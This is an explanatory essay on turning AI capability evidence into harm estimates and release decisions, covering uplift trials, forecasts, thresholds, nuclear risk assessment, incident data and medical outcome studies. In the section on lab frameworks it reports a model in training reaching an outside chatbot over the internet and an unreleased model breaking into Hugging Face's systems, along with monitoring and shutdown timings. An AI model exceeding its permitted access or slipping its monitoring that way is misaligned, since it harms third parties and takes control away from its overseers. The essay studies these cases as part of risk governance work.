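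Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend trials with three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They measure uplift as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and suggest designing trials to detect a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues' interval excludes an increase that large. Estimating harm also requires the absolute increase, because a fivefold rise from 0.1% to 0.5% adds four capable people per 1,000, while one from 10% to 50% adds 400.

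Trials also have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that results on the stand-in predict results on similar tasks. They suggest requiring the stand-in to explain at least a quarter of the variation, which could leave as much as three-quarters unexplained.

Since nobody can run a new trial for every model, they also suggest using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores. This would be the most direct way to convert a capability score into a figure for a risk model. Fitting the regression would require trials of many models with different scores, and more trials than the regression has benchmarks. Participants in Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial could switch freely between models, so the whole trial supplies about one data point.

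### How well experts predicted the trial

The laboratory trial also provided a rare chance to check expert elicitation against a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
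|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, and the virologists' median forecast was nearly eight times too high. In a model that multiplies its inputs, overestimating one input fivefold makes the result five times too high. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the forecaster groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

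The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median answer was 0.7%. This seems inconsistent with the first survey, in which the forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to succeed but put the risk at 0.3%. They had also expected more than 5% to succeed without AI, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, people who estimate the total risk directly do not seem to derive it consistently from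 their beliefs about the steps.

A 20-point difference between the groups would add about 0.4 percentage points to the forecasters' estimate of the annual risk. In the scenario Righetti modelled, a 10-point improvement plus help with planning adds about 0.9 points by his estimate and 0.5 by his reviewers'. The outcomes differ, since the forecasters' figure includes laboratory accidents and his counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths. The estimates agree to within a factor of about two, which is closer than the wide ranges would suggest, but they all rest on judgement, some of it by people who had seen one another's answers.

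The median forecast is that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, those rates differ by about three people, which is too few for a trial of that size to detect reliably.

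## Using harm estimates to decide on release

A developer who has estimated a system's expected harm still has to decide whether the figure is low enough to release it. One option is to set a limit in advance, called a risk threshold, and hold back any system that exceeds it. The main AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which depend on what a model can do.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, it must also reduce the risks during development. OpenAI put a model in the Critical category for the first time in September 2026. *Path to Astra* explains that this model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding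 each step. The number of attacks that would follow from releasing it would have to be estimated separately.

Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one model is good enough at hacking to cross a capability threshold, but only 200 vetted security teams can use it, and its expected damage is $2 million a year. A second model is below the threshold, but anyone can use it, and it adds $50 million a year to losses from ordinary fraud. The capability threshold would restrict only the first model, while a risk threshold of $10 million a year would restrict only the second.

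Capability thresholds are popular because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, but nobody can test how many criminals will use it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends combining capability thresholds with risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mostly on capability tests for individual decisions.

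In the earlier invented example, 1,000 criminals each make ten attacks a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Every percentage point added to their success rate costs victims $5 million a year. If society will accept $10 million a year of extra losses, the capability threshold is the test score at which AI raises the success rate by two points. But if the number of attacks could be three times higher or lower, the acceptable increase is anywhere from 0.7 to 6 points. The company still has to deal with this uncertainty, but only once, when it sets the threshold, instead of before every release.

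### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators have made this kind of estimate for half a century. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team traced how pump failures, valve failures and operator errors could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites.

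A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the methods were sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The panel couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it did not reject the methods.

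Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had mainly worried about a large pipe suddenly breaking. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, so the study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

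In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals, including one that a nearby resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. Since that is hard to calculate, the Commission later adopted a simpler supporting goal of no more than one core damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. The supporting goal is a benchmark for judging designs and changes to plants, and a reactor that exceeds it doesn't automatically have to shut down.

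Even this goal is difficult to check against experience. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 reactor-years, which would take the roughly 94 US reactors about 320 years. Worldwide, five power reactors have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years, when the goal would allow two. But one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, so there were only three separate accidents, and three where two were expected could easily be chance.

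AI developers have a harder job than Rasmussen's team did. Pumps and valves have long failure records, and a reactor runs for decades, while a company may replace an AI model within months. The precedent may still be useful for choosing what to limit. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths because it comes earlier in the chain of events. A health service can count the emergencies that an AI system and its human checkers both miss, so it could similarly limit that number and treat the number of resulting deaths as a rougher estimate.

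### What current frameworks ask for

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition includes no acceptable probability of such harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

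OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review assesses the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it doesn't yet think that training them to behave well is enough to prevent harm.

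That report gives response times, not expected injuries or losses. In September 2026, a model in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that helps little if people take hours to give the order. Someone estimating the harm from an escaped model should count the whole delay, including the time people take to give the order.

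Capability thresholds also fail when a company misjudges a capability. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring is now mandatory for the most capable training runs and adds about 20% to their computing. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on how much harm the monitoring prevents, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

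In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now publishes risk reports that cover a model's abilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards together. This is closer to a harm estimate, but the conclusions have tended to be in words rather than numbers. A 2025 pilot report on sabotage called the risk very low but not completely negligible. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the first reading implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second 100.

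The wording of Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a risk threshold. The framework defines several critical capability levels partly by whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company still has to decide how much harm is severe and how to estimate expected harm from a test result.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that they must also model the "pathways" by which a risk could materialise. But the estimates can be qualitative, so "unlikely" and "high impact" are acceptable answers. Signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add harm estimates.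 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law.

Outside graders also give credit for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of external testers. Better tests improve one input to a harm estimate, but a company could lead this ranking without publishing an estimate.

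### Failures that no component causes

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users, their instructions and the organisation around them. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe distinguishes safety from reliability, which a component can have by itself. Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate facial recognition can do great harm when someone uses it to persecute people, while flying can be safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

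Multiplying component failure rates can severely underestimate harm when one component is set up to rely on another. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of the prescriptions it drafts, and a hospital's checking software misses 1% of dangerous mistakes. Multiplying gives one uncaught mistake in 10,000 prescriptions. But if someone has configured the software to skip AI-drafted prescriptions, assuming the AI has already checked them, the actual rate is one in 100. The estimate is then a hundred times too low, even though both programs work as intended.

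Hoffmann describes a case in which harm didn't depend on an error. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and they were less likely to arrest anyone when they arrived. An analyst who looked only at how often the system misclassified fireworks as gunshots would have missed this harm.

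Yu and colleagues take Dobbe's objection to mean that probabilistic risk assessment may not suit AI. They reply that the objection applies equally to nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields know that their models are incomplete, and use them to compare orders of magnitude, find the main sources of risk and set conservative lower bounds. They then add safety margins and use other methods to look for dangerous interactions.

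The comparison with nuclear power doesn't refute Dobbe's argument, because a method can have the same flaw in two industries. The reply about use is stronger, because the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of total risk.

A harm estimate that leaves out some routes to harm is a lower bound, provided the inputs it does include are not too high. An estimate above the limit is then a good reason to hold a system back, but an estimate below the limit is a much weaker reason to release it. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated the success rate of novices with AI about fivefold, so a misuse model that relied on their forecasts could overestimate the total harm even if it left out some routes.

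Analysts can also try to include the interactions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists hazards that arise when two of a system's capabilities combine, when AI systems affect one another, and when harm builds up as it spreads through society. Such a list would help a hospital notice the misconfigured checking software, but someone would still have to guess the probability of that mistake or measure it in the hospital.

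Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that safety-critical work may need simpler, more specialised systems. That goes further than the argument supports, because a general-purpose model can be part of a narrow, well-tested system, such as one that only drafts discharge letters for a doctor to sign. Dobbe's claim that nobody can call the model safe before knowing how people will use it is better supported.

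### False precision and convenient numbers

A single number also looks more certain than it is. The triage assistant from the earlier calculation had a median estimate of 50 serious harms per million consultations, a 95% range of 6 to 450, and a mean of about 94. It would pass a limit of 100 per million whether the health service used the median or the mean, but under the same assumptions there is about a 27% chance that the true figure is above 100. A usable risk threshold therefore has to specify which statistic must be under the limit. A cautious regulator could require a 95% chance that the true figure is under the limit, and this assistant would fail because its chance is only about 73%.

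Estimates near a limit are also easy to manipulate. Raising any one of the assistant's four inputs by 7% would push the mean above 100. Lowering all four by 16%, far less than the uncertainty in each, would halve the mean. A company that wants to launch a product could make changes of that size without anyone lying, by choosing the more favourable of two reasonable studies for each input.

A company can adjust a verbal standard to suit its decision at least as easily as a numerical estimate. If it decides that it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk, outsiders may have no calculation to check. With a published estimate, they can at least see which input changed between the draft and the launch. To make an estimate harder to manipulate, a company can fix its limit, method and data sources before it sees the results, much as OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour.

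Who makes the estimate also matters. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August 2026 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. In November, OpenAI began giving a role to outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work on site to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These assessors could also check the inputs to a harm estimate, some of which outsiders cannot otherwise see.

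OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Yu and colleagues cite an argument by Touzet and colleagues that safety cases can't replace risk modelling, because they don't aim to estimate how likely or severe a harm is. A safety case could still use a harm estimate as one piece of evidence and explain what would make the estimate wrong.

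### Incidents without a denominator

A harm estimate can be checked against the harm that actually happens. Since 2020, the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected more than 1,200 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Hoffmann used over 200 of them to identify six ways that AI leads to harm, then tested the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents.

Failures of the AI system, such as errors and bias, played a part in 89 of the 200 recorded incidents in the sample. The other 111 involved only other causes, such as deliberate misuse, attacks on the system, poor human oversight, or a system that worked as designed but didn't suit its setting. If the sample is representative, an estimate based only on error rates would leave out more than half of recorded incidents.

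Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities, citing cases in which simple, specialised systems did damage. Starbucks, for example, used a scheduling algorithm that matched staff to expected customer numbers, which gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. Hoffmann argues that how people design, test and use a system matters more than how powerful it is, and that rules based on computing power will therefore overlook many harmful systems.

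The cases show that weak systems can be dangerous, but they are much poorer evidence about how harm changes with capability, because the database records harms but not uses. Suppose an old recommendation algorithm appears in 50 incidents over a billion uses, and a new AI agent appears in ten incidents over ten million uses. The algorithm has five times as many incidents, but the agent's rate per use is 20 times higher.

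Specialised algorithms have been in use longer than today's most capable models, so they have had more time to build up a record. The worst harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, such as a deliberate epidemic, haven't happened, so they can't appear in the database at any level of capability. A regulator could reasonably use Hoffmann's findings to justify rules for simple systems, but not to drop the rules for powerful ones.

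The count of harms is also skewed toward what makes news, because the database relies on journalists, as Hoffmann acknowledges. A single entry can cover one injury or many. Some harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, rarely appear as separate events. The database gained 279 incidents between January and October 2025, but that number could rise because AI became more dangerous, more people used it, or reporters took more interest.

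### What Waymo can measure

Waymo's driverless cars are a rare case in which the number of uses is known. The company's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

A figure like this needs a count of crashes, a count of miles, and a human crash rate for similar roads. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so a national average would be the wrong comparison. The Waymo and human crash counts must also be equally complete. Waymo has to report its crashes to the US government, but by an official estimate, about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. If human drivers have 100 crashes and Waymo has 18 over the same number of miles, police records would contain only about 68 of the human ones, and an uncorrected comparison would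 show 74% fewer crashes instead of 82%.

A robotaxi also drives more miles per passenger trip than a private car, because it travels empty between passengers. If a third of its miles were empty, crashes per passenger trip would be about 73% lower than for human drivers. That is still a large improvement, and it would be the better figure for a city deciding whether to replace private cars with robotaxis. Neither figure applies to people who would otherwise take the train, because both compare robotaxis with human drivers.

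Even 270 million miles are too few to conclude much about deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The injury figure is therefore strong evidence about crashes that injure someone but much weaker evidence about fatal ones.

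Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks matter. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo took part in that study too, but claims data has different gaps from crash reports, and the result was in the same direction.

Chatbot companies know how many conversations they host, so they also have a denominator, but they mostly lack a count of injuries. A crashed car stays on the road for the police to find, but someone who follows bad medical advice at home may never connect the outcome with the chatbot, and the company may never hear about it.

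### What happened to patients

Hospitals record patient outcomes, and a few studies have used those records to measure how medical AI affects patients' health. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) describes a randomised trial of 15,965 patients in Taiwan, in which an AI system read patients' heart tracings and alerted doctors to those at high risk of dying. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include cancers that the first screening missed.

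*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study.

| Study | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Died within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| MASAI | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
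| Korom and colleagues | Not feeling better at follow-up | 3.8% | 4.3% |

The heart study has the most impressive result, about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But the 95% interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be very small. The alerts also prompted doctors to pay more attention to certain patients, which another hospital might not have the staff to do.

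In the Swedish trial, the interval cancer rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than the usual two human readers, and AI support met that standard while greatly reducing the reading work. A health service short of radiologists therefore has a good reason to adopt it, even if it prevents no cancers.

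The Kenyan study bears most directly on converting errors into harm. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the difference in how patients felt afterwards was small enough to be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so even a real drop in errors may change few outcomes. These data neither support nor rule out the assumption that 16% fewer errors means 16% less harm.

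Some studies of patients' outcomes don't measure the effect of the AI system. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed an AI warning system for sepsis in five US hospitals. Among 6,877 patients whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Because the system had flagged all of these patients, this result compares quick responses with slow ones, and a ward that responds quickly may give better care in other ways. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would need to compare patients with and without it.

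### Releasing in stages

A developer can collect this kind of evidence before a full launch by releasing a system to a small group first. Suppose a health service will accept at most one serious harm per 10,000 consultations from the triage assistant. It could run 30,000 consultations and expand only if none led to serious harm, which would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious harm at the limit.

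That rule would reject many systems that are safe enough. If the assistant really causes 50 serious harms per million consultations, half the limit, it would cause 1.5 on average in the pilot. The chance that it causes none in the pilot is 22%.

The health service would do better to count uncaught misses, which are more common than serious harm, just as the nuclear regulators counted core damage. If one in ten uncaught misses does serious harm, the limit of one harm per 10,000 consultations equals ten uncaught misses per 10,000, or 30 in the pilot. The assistant would average 15. If expansion were allowed after 20 or fewer misses, the assistant would pass about 92% of the time, and a system exactly at the limit would pass only about 4% of the time.

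To apply this rule, independent reviewers would have to search the pilot's records for emergencies that both the assistant and the staff missed. The rule also assumes that one in ten of these uncaught misses does serious harm. If the true figure is three in ten, a system that just passes with 20 misses would cause about six serious harms in 30,000 consultations, twice the limit. The health service should therefore keep following up patients whose emergencies were missed after it expands use of the assistant, and allow fewer misses if more of these patients come to harm than it assumed.
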